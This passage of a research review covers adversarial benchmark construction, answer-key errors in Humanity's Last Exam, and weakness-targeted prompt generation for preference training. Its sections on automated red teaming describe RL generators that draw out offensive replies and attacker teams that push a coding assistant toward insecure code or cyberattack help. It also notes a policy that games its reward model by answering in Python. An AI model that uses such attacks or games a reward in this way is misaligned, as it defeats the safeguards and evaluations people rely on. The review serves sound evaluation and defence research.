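| None | | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| Smallest MiniBERTa | 60.2% | 87.2% | 85.8% |
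| BERT (base) | 82.7% | 81.3% | 79.2% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 89.6% | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| DeBERTa v3 (large) | 90.8% | 73.2% | 73.2% |

Agreement could not fall below 60%, because both datasets accepted only examples with at least three matching labels out of five. With the strongest filter, agreement fell about halfway to that minimum. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. But disagreement cannot fully explain the models' low scores. One of the five annotators, picked at random, would match the majority label 73% of the time, while the best model matched it 45% of the time. The 73% is slightly inflated because the annotator's own vote counts towards the majority.

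Phang and colleagues suggested filtering with a varied group of models, which might spread the disadvantage more evenly. This would still leave a surplus of disputed examples, since every filter produced one. For those examples, they proposed collecting more labels and scoring models on how well they predict the distribution of human answers.

### A smaller check on human-written tests

They also tested the models on Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA, after training them only on the standard datasets for each task. About half of the models scored at chance on round 1 of Adversarial NLI, and most did on rounds 2 and 3, except the largest DeBERTa models. RoBERTa, which rounds 2 and 3 were built to fool, scored well below chance, whereas a model that simply lacked the skill would score near chance.

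The results on AdversarialQA were similar. Questions written against stronger targets were harder for models in general, and better models still tended to score higher. This is the study's best evidence for the advocates, since it suggests that human-written sets preserve much of the ranking of models and mainly penalise the target. But only two of the 18 models had been targets for these datasets, and neither was among the strongest models used as filters, which had changed the rankings most. Phang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about human-written sets. They advised researchers to evaluate a wide range of models and not to judge a test's difficulty by the target's own score.

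### Humanity's Last Exam and its answer key

A prominent recent test of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025. Nearly 1,000 academics and other experts wrote its questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes and a chance at co-authorship. A question went to human reviewers only if several leading models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than random guessing. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, according to Scale AI. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this screening. The final public set has 2,500 questions.

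Those four models first scored between 2.7% and 8.0%, and *Humanity's Last Exam* acknowledges that the low scores are partly by design. The scores are therefore weaker evidence of what the models know than the same scores would be on an exam whose questions had not been selected to fool models.

Models fail questions with wrong answer keys as reliably as they fail hard ones. Suppose contributors to Humanity's Last Exam had the wrong answer in 5% of their 70,000 attempts, and the models never gave the same wrong answer. Then 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers, or 27%, would have had a wrong key. The reviewers would have had to catch these errors, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and were not required to check its accuracy in full.

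The article reports that an audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, found that published literature contradicted about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers. The exam's organisers did their own check and found 18%. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer.

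*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest repair effort so far. Experts, helped by language models, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain, often because a question depended on unstated assumptions. Some revisions changed only the explanation accompanying an answer, which does not affect scores. The table gives percent accuracy on all text-only questions, then on those whose problem or answer changed.

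| Model | All, original | All, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

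About a quarter of the text questions appear to have had a faulty problem or answer, judging by each model's gain on the whole set divided by its gain on the changed questions. Correcting these questions raised every model's score on the whole set by 8 to 12 points but didn't change the order of the models, except to break a tie. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

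Errors in HLE also affected its other main finding, that models are badly calibrated, meaning their stated confidence does not match how often they are right. Revision lowered every model's calibration error by 7 to 10 points. When the answer key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident.

These gains may be somewhat overstated because language models proposed some of the corrections. Experts made the final choice, but a model's answer is more likely to match one that other models helped to find. Zhai and colleagues also work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, but Qwen's gain was one of the smaller ones.

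HLE has no control group of questions by the same experts that did not go through the model check, so it is unknown how many of its errors the selection caused. Evidence from ordinary benchmarks suggests it caused many. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) examined popular benchmarks on which models already score highly and found that, on most of them, bad labels or bad questions accounted for most of the remaining model errors. Keeping only the questions that models fail would retain these faulty items and drop most of the sound ones.

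### Choosing which models do the filtering

Some newer benchmarks keep the filtering models separate from the models they rank. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test of factual knowledge that kept only questions that five open-weight models all got wrong. Its designers chose open-weight models so that the selection would not put the proprietary models being compared at a disadvantage. This follows the advice of Phang and colleagues, although the open models may still share weaknesses with some of the proprietary ones. The designers also kept only questions whose answers were supported by a Wikipedia page, which offers some protection against wrong answer keys.

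*EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions, uses a less strict rule than HLE's. Claude Haiku 4.5 answers each question five times, and a model from another family grades the answers against a checklist. The question stays if the answers meet no more than 60% of the checklist on average. Haiku's average is between 50% and 60% on 176 of the 413 questions, so the test keeps many questions that Haiku can partly answer and loses less coverage than it would under HLE's rule. But it filters with only one model, and if Phang and colleagues' results carry over to current systems, the test would put other Claude models at a disadvantage.

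## When a language model helps write or replaces the writer

People came up with the ideas for most of the adversarial examples described so far, which makes the examples slow and expensive to produce. A language model can write hundreds of thousands of questions at little extra cost per question, so researchers have used models to assist human writers and sometimes to replace them. Developers do much the same when they generate prompts for preference training, so these experiments are the closest precedent for that practice.

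### A generator trained on human attacks

In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues trained a model to imitate the people who wrote AdversarialQA. Their pipeline had four steps.

1. The software takes a passage from Wikipedia.
2. A version of RoBERTa scores every stretch of the passage as a possible answer, and the software keeps the likelier ones.
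3. BART, a model that generates text, writes a question for each answer. It learned to do this from AdversarialQA's 30,000 training questions and 10,000 questions from SQuAD.
4. Six question answering models, which differ only in their random seed, answer the new question. If at least five give the intended answer, the question stays as it is. Otherwise, if at least two agree with each other, their answer replaces the intended one. If no two agree, the software drops the question.

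The human examples used to train BART shaped the questions it generated. For a passage on the television series *Doctor Who* and the answer "Derek Jacobi", a version trained only on SQuAD generated a question about who portrayed the Master in a particular episode, while a version trained only on AdversarialQA generated "Who played the Master first, Derek Jacobi or John Simm?"

Harder questions were also invalid more often. In a manual check of 30 questions per version, 23 from the version trained only on AdversarialQA were valid, compared with 28 from the version trained on both sources. Most of the invalid questions did not fit their intended answers. The fourth step fixed much of this. When RoBERTa was trained only on synthetic questions, its F1 on the questions written against RoBERTa was 32.4 without that step and 45.9 with it. A stricter rule, which kept a question only if all six models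 gave the intended answer, led to a lower F1 of 40.3, probably because it removed hard questions along with the bad ones.

This filter does the opposite of adversarial selection, since it favours questions on which models agree. The adversarial element comes entirely from the human examples that BART imitated. Synthetic questions alone did not fully replace human ones. A model trained only on synthetic data scored 2.2, 6.6 and 8.3 points lower on the three AdversarialQA tests than a model trained on SQuAD and AdversarialQA, despite having more than three times as many training questions.

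The synthetic questions worked better as a supplement to the human data. The researchers trained RoBERTa on the synthetic questions first and then on the human data. The table gives F1 scores on the AdversarialQA tests and, in the last column, how often new crowd workers fooled each model.

| Training data | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa | Fooled by new writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
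| SQuAD | 64.2 | 43.3 | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD + AdversarialQA | 73.9 | 64.8 | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| The same + 314,811 synthetic questions | 76.0 | 68.3 | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| The same + 1.5 million more on other passages | 76.2 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 12.3% |

For the last column, 135 workers, each randomly assigned to one of the four models, wrote 3,092 questions. They earned 20 cents per question, plus 50 cents for each one that an expert confirmed had fooled the model. The figure is the average of the workers' individual success rates, so a few prolific workers cannot dominate it.

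Which data helped most depends on whether the model is judged by fixed tests or by live writers trying to fool it. Adding AdversarialQA doubled the F1 score on the questions written against RoBERTa, but new writers fooled the model only about three points less often. Adding synthetic questions raised the test scores by two to five points and halved the writers' success. Bartolo and colleagues concluded that fixed adversarial tests can understate gains in live use. Their AdversarialQA result suggests that such tests can also overstate gains, as expected when the test is built from the errors of a SQuAD-trained RoBERTa. With 30 to 40 writers per model, the live rates are imprecise, and the gap between 8.8% and 12.3% could easily be chance.

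On the outside tests, synthetic data improved results on nine of the twelve MRQA datasets, by as much as 8.8 points on SearchQA, but the version with 1.5 million extra questions lost about five points on TriviaQA. The data also helped ELECTRA, a model with a different design. Thrush and colleagues report that an ELECTRA model trained with the synthetic questions led Dynabench's question answering leaderboard in 2022 with an F1 of 82.7, against 76.1 for the default version.

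Collecting more human data might have helped less than adding synthetic data. RoBERTa's scores had begun to level off at five or six thousand human adversarial questions, and going from 8,000 to 10,000 added half a point. But the live trial had no model trained on an equally large set of synthetic questions in SQuAD's style, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from using adversarial examples and how much from using more data.

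### Suggestions for human writers

Later in 2021, Bartolo and colleagues used a similar generator to help people write questions, which was the main purpose of *Models in the Loop*. The second randomized trial discussed above compared the paper's two baselines without an assistant. With the assistant, again a version of BART, the writer highlighted an answer and received a suggested question to accept, edit or ignore. In some settings the assistant also suggested the answer.

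The researchers varied the assistant's training data and the order of its suggestions. The assistant could first show its most likely questions, the questions the target model answered worst, or the questions on which the target model was least confident. The table shows eight of the twenty settings. The assistant was trained on SQuAD in the standard rows and on AdversarialQA in the adversarial rows. The times are medians.

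| Setting | Seconds per question | Verified error rate | Minutes per verified error | F1 against RoBERTa | MRQA mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no assistant | 57.2 | 0.63% | 192 | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| Standard, likeliest first | 37.5 | 0.62% | 145 | 20.3 | 53.6 |
| Standard, target's worst first | 55.6 | 4.02% | 29 | 20.0 | 54.3 |
| Adversarial, no assistant | 61.5 | 1.86% | 81 | 26.9 | 58.8 |
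| Adversarial, likeliest first | 54.2 | 3.09% | 41 | 29.8 | 56.8 |
| Adversarial, target's worst first | 63.9 | 6.30% | 21 | 28.1 | 56.7 |
| Adversarial, likeliest first, with answers | 38.5 | 5.63% | 16 | 30.7 | 55.9 |
| Adversarial, target's worst first, with answers | 44.2 | 9.46% | 11 | 30.3 | 55.2 |

The assistant made writers much more productive. In the last row, assisted writers worked 28% faster than unassisted adversarial writers and fooled the target five times as often, so a verified error took 11 minutes of work instead of 81. They used the assistant sparingly, requesting fewer than one suggestion per question on average.

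Assisted adversarial data did better on some tests and worse on others. They raised the score on questions written against RoBERTa by up to 3.8 points and on those written against BERT by up to 6.1, but on MRQA all fifteen assisted adversarial settings scored below the unassisted one. Across the sixteen adversarial settings, the verified error rate correlates at 0.64 with the score against RoBERTa and at −0.59 with the MRQA average. The first correlation may be partly due to assistants that had learned from AdversarialQA and so wrote questions resembling its tests. Adding a small sample of SQuAD questions to the training data changed the results, and the best then came from an assistant that was trained on adversarial data and showed its most likely questions first.

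In one of the standard settings, writers were not trying to fool any model, but they saw suggestions chosen because the target answered them badly. They fooled the target more than twice as often as the unassisted adversarial writers, yet a model trained on their data scored 4.5 points lower on MRQA. This fits the earlier evidence that a writer's effort to find something hard improves training data more than the target's errors alone.

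### A generator rewarded for failures

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) replaced the human writer with a version of Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. It wrote opening questions for conversations, a chatbot built on the same model replied, and a smaller classifier judged whether each reply was offensive.

Without any optimization, half a million questions produced offensive replies 3.7% of the time, which still amounted to 18,444 failures. The researchers then tried several ways to raise the rate. The most direct was reinforcement learning, which rewarded the generator for each offensive reply it drew out. To keep it from repeating itself, they added a penalty for moving away from its starting point:

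loss = α × (distance from the starting generator) + (1 − α) × (loss from the reward).

With α at 0.4, the questions were about as varied as those that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier project, and about as likely to draw offensive replies. With α at 0.3, more than 40% of the replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the generator kept asking versions of what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

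The collapse happens because the reward scores each question separately. The hundredth variation on a successful question gets the same reward as the first, so training doesn't push the generator to find another weakness. Human writers paid per error have the same incentive, and the hate speech annotators who reused one sentence for every group responded to it in the same way. Retraining the chatbot would make the trick stop working, but it stayed fixed in this experiment. Putting some of the questions that caused failures into the generator's prompt as examples raised the failure rate and kept the questions about as varied as before, but this method found failures less often than reinforcement learning did.

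### Teams of attackers and defenders

Another way to keep attacks varied is to have several groups build generators independently. *Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition Amazon ran with ten university teams. Five built automatic attackers that tried to get a coding assistant to write insecure code or help with a cyberattack. The other five built the assistants, each starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. In each of four tournaments, every attacker held 200 conversations with every assistant, and the teams used the results to prepare for the next tournament. The labelled dataset has 19,683 conversations.

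The scoring addressed the problem Perez and colleagues had encountered. An attacker's score was its success rate multiplied by a measure of how varied the wording of its successful attacks was. A defender's score was its success rate multiplied by the fourth power of its usefulness on harmless tasks, so an assistant that lost a tenth of its usefulness lost about a third of its score. The diversity measure rewarded new wording even for an old strategy, and attackers still concentrated increasingly on insecure code because it was easier to elicit than malicious help. Goyal and colleagues suggested penalizing such imbalance in future competitions.

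Judging was also difficult. A program first scanned the code for vulnerabilities, and three security experts reviewed conversations in which it found none. On a sample of 3,900 conversations, the experts' agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.385, far below the 0.68 to 0.72 in Adversarial NLI. Of the 593 conversations that a majority judged to be a defender's failure, the experts were not unanimous on 62%.

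Goyal and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B, an open model, on parts of the data. They reported relative improvements of 18.47% and 29.42%.

| Test | Training conversations | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code when given a coding instruction | 9,942 | 72.60% | 86.01% | 13.4 |
| Refusal of requests for help with cyberattacks | 13,336 | 57.10% | 73.90% | 16.8 |

Only the first tests secure coding. The second counts refusals, and a model can raise that number by refusing more requests of every kind. More importantly, the researchers compared the trained model only with the same model before training. They did not train another copy on an equal amount of ordinary data, such as harmless coding conversations with secure answers, so the experiment does not show that competition produced better training data than a cheaper method would have.

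The researchers also selected training data differently than in adversarial collection. They kept the conversations in which the defender had not failed, because a failed one contains no good answer to learn from. A model's error in a classification task comes with the correct label, but when a model writes free text, someone has to supply or choose a better answer. The trained Mistral model therefore learned from other systems' successful answers to difficult requests, and part of its gain may come from imitating systems with better defences.

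### Retraining over rounds, with an outside test

Several 2026 projects automate the cycle and measure progress on attacks kept out of training. *CHASE* (2026) trains an attacking model and a defending model in turn, and scores how much useful help the defender gives with harmful requests under five such attacks. The original model's score works out at about 0.48, and it fell to 0.272 after the first round, 0.162 after the second and 0.115 after the third. Each round after the first lowered the score by about half as much as the one before.

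The attacker's raw success rate rose from 51% to 76% over the three rounds, but the score for the help it obtained fell from 0.47 to 0.22. Counting successful attacks would therefore have been misleading, because many of the later ones gave the attacker little help. Similarly, when human writers face a strong model, a growing share of its apparent errors are not real errors.

*DARWIN* (2026) gives clearer support for adapting the attacks than the 20-round human study, where retraining added an uncertain 1.2 points for ALBERT. It trains a filter for harmful requests against a generator whose pool of strategies grows from 50 to 200. Attacks from families left out of training succeeded 54% of the time against the early filter and 26% against the final one. With the pool fixed at 50 strategies, the rate was still 49%. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of training examples, generating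 attacks during training also worked better than a fixed dataset made with all 200 strategies, so the greater variety of strategies does not explain the whole advantage.

Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*, kept their evaluation data out of the loop by setting it aside before generating anything. They then repeatedly retrained a detector on the malicious prompts it had missed. Generating prompts in volume also produced many that failed. In the first iteration, a judging model gave 65% of them its lowest score, meaning they had drawn no harmful answer.

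Generated examples can also be broken or too hard to learn from. *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) trains an image-editing model to alter pictures so that another model answers questions about them wrongly. An altered picture enters the training data only if the previous version of the answering model gets it right in three to seven of ten attempts. A picture the model gets right half the time has an 89% chance of passing, while one it gets right 5% of the time has about a 1% chance. This filter removes most pictures spoiled by the editing, but also some valid pictures that the model most needs to learn from.

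### What changes and what stays

The experiments differ in where the target model's errors affect the data and in who checks the result.

| Design | Who writes | Where the target's errors enter | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic questions | BART | Through the human examples it imitates | Six question answering models |
| Writing assistant | People with suggestions | Through the bonus and, in some settings, the choice of suggestions | Three other people |
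| Rewarded generator | Gopher | Through the generator's reward | A classifier |
| Adversarial Arena | Teams' automatic attackers | Through the attackers' ranking | A code scanner, then three experts |

A language model can write far more examples at a lower cost per example, which helps find rare failures. If one in 100,000 of a generator's questions is of a certain kind, half a million questions will include about five, while a round of 550 would almost certainly include none. Generating more questions doesn't help with a kind that the generator never writes. In the selection rule, q now comes from the generator instead of human writers, and the data still contain only failures that q can produce. Reinforcement learning narrows q further by moving it towards questions that have already worked.

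Human and machine writers therefore miss different things. Perez and colleagues found that 36% of the human adversaries' questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the model-generated ones, and concluded that the two approaches complement each other. The BART generator could write comparison questions because people had thought of them first.

Using a model to write questions may change the checking more than the writing. When people wrote 550 hypotheses a round, other people could review each one. People can't review half a million questions that way, so a model usually judges which failures are real. Its mistakes then enter the data, as the writers' mistakes used to, and a generator rewarded by that model will learn to produce more questions that it misjudges.

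## What these results predict for weakness-targeted preference prompts

Generating prompts from a language model's weaknesses follows a cycle much like that of adversarial data collection. The main difference is that developers have only a judgement about which of two replies is better, instead of a right answer that other people can check. The adversarial experiments therefore yield six predictions about weakness-targeted prompts, and preference-training results from 2024 to 2026 already provide evidence on most of them.

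### How eva chooses and rewrites prompts

*Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes eva, a method developed at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. The paper presents eva as a game in which a creator produces prompts and a solver, the policy, learns to answer them. Each round of the basic version has six steps.

1. The policy writes six answers to every prompt in the current set, and a reward model scores them.
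2. The software computes a weakness score for each prompt x, the gap between its best and worst answer: w(x) = max r(x, yᵢ) − min r(x, yᵢ), where r is the reward model's score and y₁ to y₆ are the answers.
3. The software draws a quarter of the prompts at random, with probabilities proportional to w(x).
4. A language model rewrites each drawn prompt four times in a row. It may add a constraint, replace general terms with specific ones or require more reasoning, or it may write a new prompt inspired by the old one.
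5. The software mixes 80% rewritten prompts with 20% original ones. The policy writes six answers to each, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become the preferred and rejected ones.
6. The policy trains on these pairs, and the next round starts from the updated policy.

Suppose one prompt asks for a notice telling passengers that the Harwick ferry has closed, and its six answers score between 0.23 and 0.71. Another asks when the ferry closed, and its answers score between 0.80 and 0.84. The gaps are 0.48 and 0.04, so the software is twelve times as likely to pick the first prompt for rewriting. The new version might ask for a notice of under 60 words that also names the bridge as the replacement. A prompt whose answers all score poorly, between 0.10 and 0.14, also has a gap of 0.04, so the software rarely rewrites it. Ye and colleagues wanted prompts that the policy sometimes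 answers well, because those are the ones it can learn from.

For the last step they mostly used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. For a prompt x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))]).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, π₀ is the same probability under a fixed reference model, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the policy makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely than the reference model does.

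The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model from 2024, on 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public set written mostly by people. They then trained it further on either 10,000 prompts from eva or 10,000 new UltraFeedback prompts.

| Training | Arena-Hard win rate | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | MT-Bench score (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 47.1 | 8.57 |
| 10,000 human prompts | 51.6 | 55.0 | 8.66 |
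| The same, then eva | 60.1 | 55.4 | 8.90 |
| The same, then new human prompts | 59.8 | 55.7 | 8.64 |

Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts taken from real user queries, AlpacaEval has 805 general instructions, and MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions. A GPT-4 model judged all three. Most of the gain on Arena-Hard also appeared when the policy trained on new human prompts, so the gain alone does not show a benefit from targeting. However, eva saves the effort of finding new prompts.

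### Matching the parts, and where the match fails

| Adversarial data collection | Weakness-targeted preference prompts |
|---|---|
| Target model | Current policy |
| Writer | Language model that generates or rewrites prompts |
| The target gets an example wrong | The reward model gives the answers low or widely varying scores |
| Other people confirm the label | A more trusted judge, human or model, confirms the weakness |
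| Standard data | Prompts from ordinary users |
| Retraining after each round | Choosing new prompts against the updated policy |

The selection rule also carries over to eva, but a graded weakness score replaces the yes-or-no test of whether the target model erred. Prompts for rewriting are drawn from the distribution q(x) · w(x) / W, where q(x) is the probability of prompt x in the starting set, w(x) is its weakness score, and W is the average weakness score.

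The biggest difference is that preference data have no gold label. In eva, one reward model picks the prompts and labels the answers, with no separate check by a trusted judge, so a single mistake can affect both the prompts and the labels.

The label also applies to a pair of answers rather than to the prompt. If the reward model wrongly identifies a weakness, both answers are often decent and the preference between them is almost arbitrary. This adds noise, but a mislabelled contradiction would train in a clearer error. If the weakness is real, both answers may be bad, and the policy then learns to prefer the less bad one.

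Finally, unlike BERT and the other models in the earlier experiments, Gemma 2 could already answer most questions before this training. A lopsided set of 10,000 prompts should therefore harm it less and teach it less. The preference experiments so far cover policies with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and leading models in 2026 may behave differently.

### Gains will concentrate on prompts like the targeted ones

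In AdversarialQA and the first randomized trial, adversarial training data helped mostly on adversarial tests. If this carries over, eva should help most on difficult prompts like the ones it generates.

The DPO results fit this prediction. Rewriting raised the prompts' average complexity, rated by a Gemini model, from 2.90 to 3.84 out of 5 in the first round, and shifted the mix towards maths and coding. Averaged across four training algorithms, eva scored 2.7 points higher than new human prompts on Arena-Hard, which selects for difficulty, but only 0.4 points higher on AlpacaEval. On six further tests, which include school maths and truthfulness, adding eva after DPO changed no score by more than about 0.6 points.

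Part of eva's gain on Arena-Hard may come from longer answers, because the win rates there aren't adjusted for length. After eva, the policy's answers on Arena-Hard were 13% longer on average. On AlpacaEval, its win rate rose by 3.9 points before adjusting for length but by only 0.3 after. Length is less of a problem when comparing eva with new human prompts, since those made the answers 10% longer.

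Other results are less favourable to the prediction. Ye and colleagues also ran eva inside an online reinforcement learning method, which generates and scores answers during training. After training on the original 10,000 prompts and 20,000 more, the model had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 61.0%, compared with 54.2% after 10,000 human prompts and 62.9% after 60,000. Targeted prompts brought a broad gain there, with half as much training as the largest human set.

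In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a 3-billion-parameter model write its own prompts and rewarded it when its answers to them scored badly. On AlpacaEval, this model won 40.6% of comparisons against the starting model, and a model trained on ordinary prompts from the Alpaca dataset won 40.9%, so targeting brought no overall advantage. (A win rate of 33% would mean no change, because ties count separately.) The model trained on its own prompts did clearly better on one part of the test, the open-ended conversational questions, which resemble some of the prompts it had written.

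*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports its largest gain on general instructions. A model that writes tasks, a model that answers them and a reward model were trained together, and the win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 6.2% to 28.6%. But training started from a base model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so nearly every ordinary request exposed a weakness. The study had no group trained on ordinary prompts, so we can't tell from this result whether targeting caused the gain.

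### Ordinary prompts will win early, targeted ones only over many rounds

In the 20-round study, standard data gave better results for four rounds, and then data written against a retrained model overtook them. A preference version of that experiment would compare ordinary and targeted prompts over many rounds. Ye and colleagues ran a short version, and the table gives its win rates on Arena-Hard. All four series begin with the same step on human prompts.

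| Training step | Human, 10,000 per step | eva, 10,000 per step | Human, 20,000 per step | eva, 20,000 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (human prompts only) | 51.6 | 51.6 | 53.2 | 53.2 |
| 2 | 59.8 | 60.1 | 47.0 | 59.5 |
| 3 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 46.8 | 60.0 |
| 4 | | 62.2 | | 61.4 |

With 10,000 prompts per step, neither eva's prompts nor the human prompts had a real lead. The gaps are under one point, and a win rate near 60% on 500 prompts is uncertain by about four points either way. With 20,000, eva won easily, but only because the model trained on human prompts got worse. The human prompts are unlikely to be the cause, since a single step on 60,000 of them reached 58.9. The researchers had not tuned the training settings much, which is a likelier explanation.

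These results do not show the predicted early lead for ordinary prompts. They also cannot be used to test the later crossover, because the series ended after three rounds of eva, with no human-prompt result to compare with the last. Ye and colleagues did not include an arm that kept using prompts chosen against the original policy, so they could not measure the value of refreshing the policy.

The longer runs lack ordinary prompts for comparison. *Arena Learning* (2024) reports gains in each of three rounds of training on AI-judged contests between models. Chu and colleagues' model improved through all ten rounds. By contrast, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, reran R-Zero, a method in which one copy of a model writes maths questions and another copy answers them. Performance peaked in the third round, and by the tenth the score was 11.6 points below the starting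 model's. More rounds of targeting can therefore make a model worse, which never happened in the 20-round study.

### False weaknesses will grow as the policy improves

The formula for mislabelled errors also gives the share of false weaknesses among the prompts that a judge flags. Here, the target model's error rate becomes the share of prompts that the policy actually answers badly, and the writers' probability of mislabelling becomes the probability that the judge misjudges an answer, whether the answer is good or bad.

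| Prompts the policy really answers badly | False weaknesses if the judge errs 10% of the time | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 21% | 37% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 69% | 79% |
| 5% | 68% | 83% | 89% |

These error rates are plausible. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of noisy labels in public preference datasets ranges from small to nearly 50%, and notes that disagreement is higher on complex or ambiguous prompts. Since targeted methods produce complex prompts, the judge's error rate may rise over the rounds.

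Scoring prompts by the gap between answers, as eva does, has the same problem. Suppose all six answers to a prompt are equally good, and the reward model's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation s. The expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is then about 2.5s. If the answers' true quality also varies with standard deviation s, the expected gap is only about 3.6s. The software would therefore often rewrite prompts that have no weakness. As the policy improves and its answers become more alike, noise accounts for more of each gap.

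Models also write themselves some prompts that are impossible to answer well. After 1,000 steps, the model trained by Kuba and colleagues wrote a prompt that began "Follow these steps to build a functional submarine", gave no steps, and allowed only a scuba tank. Any answer should score badly, so we learn nothing about the policy from the score. In other runs, the policy learned to answer most questions with Python code because one reward model scored such answers highly. The researchers reduced both problems by adding a second score for the quality of the prompt and the answer.

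Chu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on preference labels. They trained the reward model on pairs labeled by assuming that the answering model would usually beat the task-writing model on the same task. An outside judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with 87.9% of these labels at first but only about 66% later, where chance is 50%. Chu and colleagues attributed the fall to harder tasks, on which both models did poorly. A second kind of pair was labeled by assuming that an answer assembled from subtasks beats one written in a single attempt. Claude agreed with only 21.1% of those labels in the first round, but with 70% to 80% later. The reliability of labels can therefore rise or fall over rounds, depending on the labeling method.

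Research on model-written maths questions shows a similar decline. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to check 200 of R-Zero's questions per round, and the share of valid ones fell from 76.5% to 39.5% over five rounds. R-Zero then keeps only questions that the answering model answers with partial consistency. Invalid questions are about 1.7 times as likely as valid ones to pass this filter, so only 27.6% of the remaining questions were valid. Repairing 507 invalid questions in a training set of 1,273 raised the trained model's average maths score from 46.5 to 49.9. According to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of R-Zero's answer labels fell from 79% to 63% as its question writer got stronger.

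A model can keep improving even as its training labels become less accurate. In *VisPlay* (2025), which trains models on questions about images, estimated label accuracy fell from 72% to 61%, while the model's accuracy on first-round questions rose from 44% to 49%. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that labels became more accurate over three rounds, but it selects questions from an existing pool and adds harder ones gradually.

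All of these studies measured invalid questions or wrong labels. The right measure for testing the prediction is the share of flagged prompts on which a trusted person finds the policy's answers good, tracked as the policy improves. No preference-training study appears to have reported this share.

### Prompts will narrow without limits on repetition

Writers in the randomized trial increasingly wrote the types of questions their target model missed, and a question generator rewarded for eliciting offensive replies came to ask mostly about being invisible. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) gives a reason to expect similar narrowing in models that write tasks for other models. A task writer can earn its highest reward by sticking to one kind of task on which the solver cannot keep improving, and learning then stops.

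R-Zero's questions did become less varied, even though it groups questions by shared wording and penalises large groups. In a sample of 200 questions from the fifth round, Li and colleagues found that three types of problem made up 59.5%, while the wording-based method split the largest type into 22 groups. *R-Diverse* (2026) also describes questions that look varied while the training signal comes from a few recurring patterns. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the question writer stagnates early in training, at about the point where the solver stopped improving in earlier work.

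Those experiments used problems with checkable answers, and there is less evidence from preference training. Each of eva's rewritten prompts starts from an existing one, as in the sentiment project where writers edited real reviews, and this should limit drift. But in one printed example, three successive rewrites of a request for a transaction manager still asked for one, in increasingly elaborate language, and only the fourth changed the subject. The shift towards maths and coding is also a kind of narrowing, though Ye and colleagues saw it as a useful curriculum. Chu and colleagues' model kept improving with the same wording-based penalty as R-Zero, but they did not report results without it.

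*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) argues nearly the reverse. It reports that a model generating instructions without guidance produces too many of the kind it already handles well, and proposes prompts aimed at the model's failures as the remedy. Both accounts can be right, because targeted prompts may be more varied than the model's unguided ones and still much narrower than what ordinary users ask.

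### Keeping only the worst failures will do less than keeping whole batches

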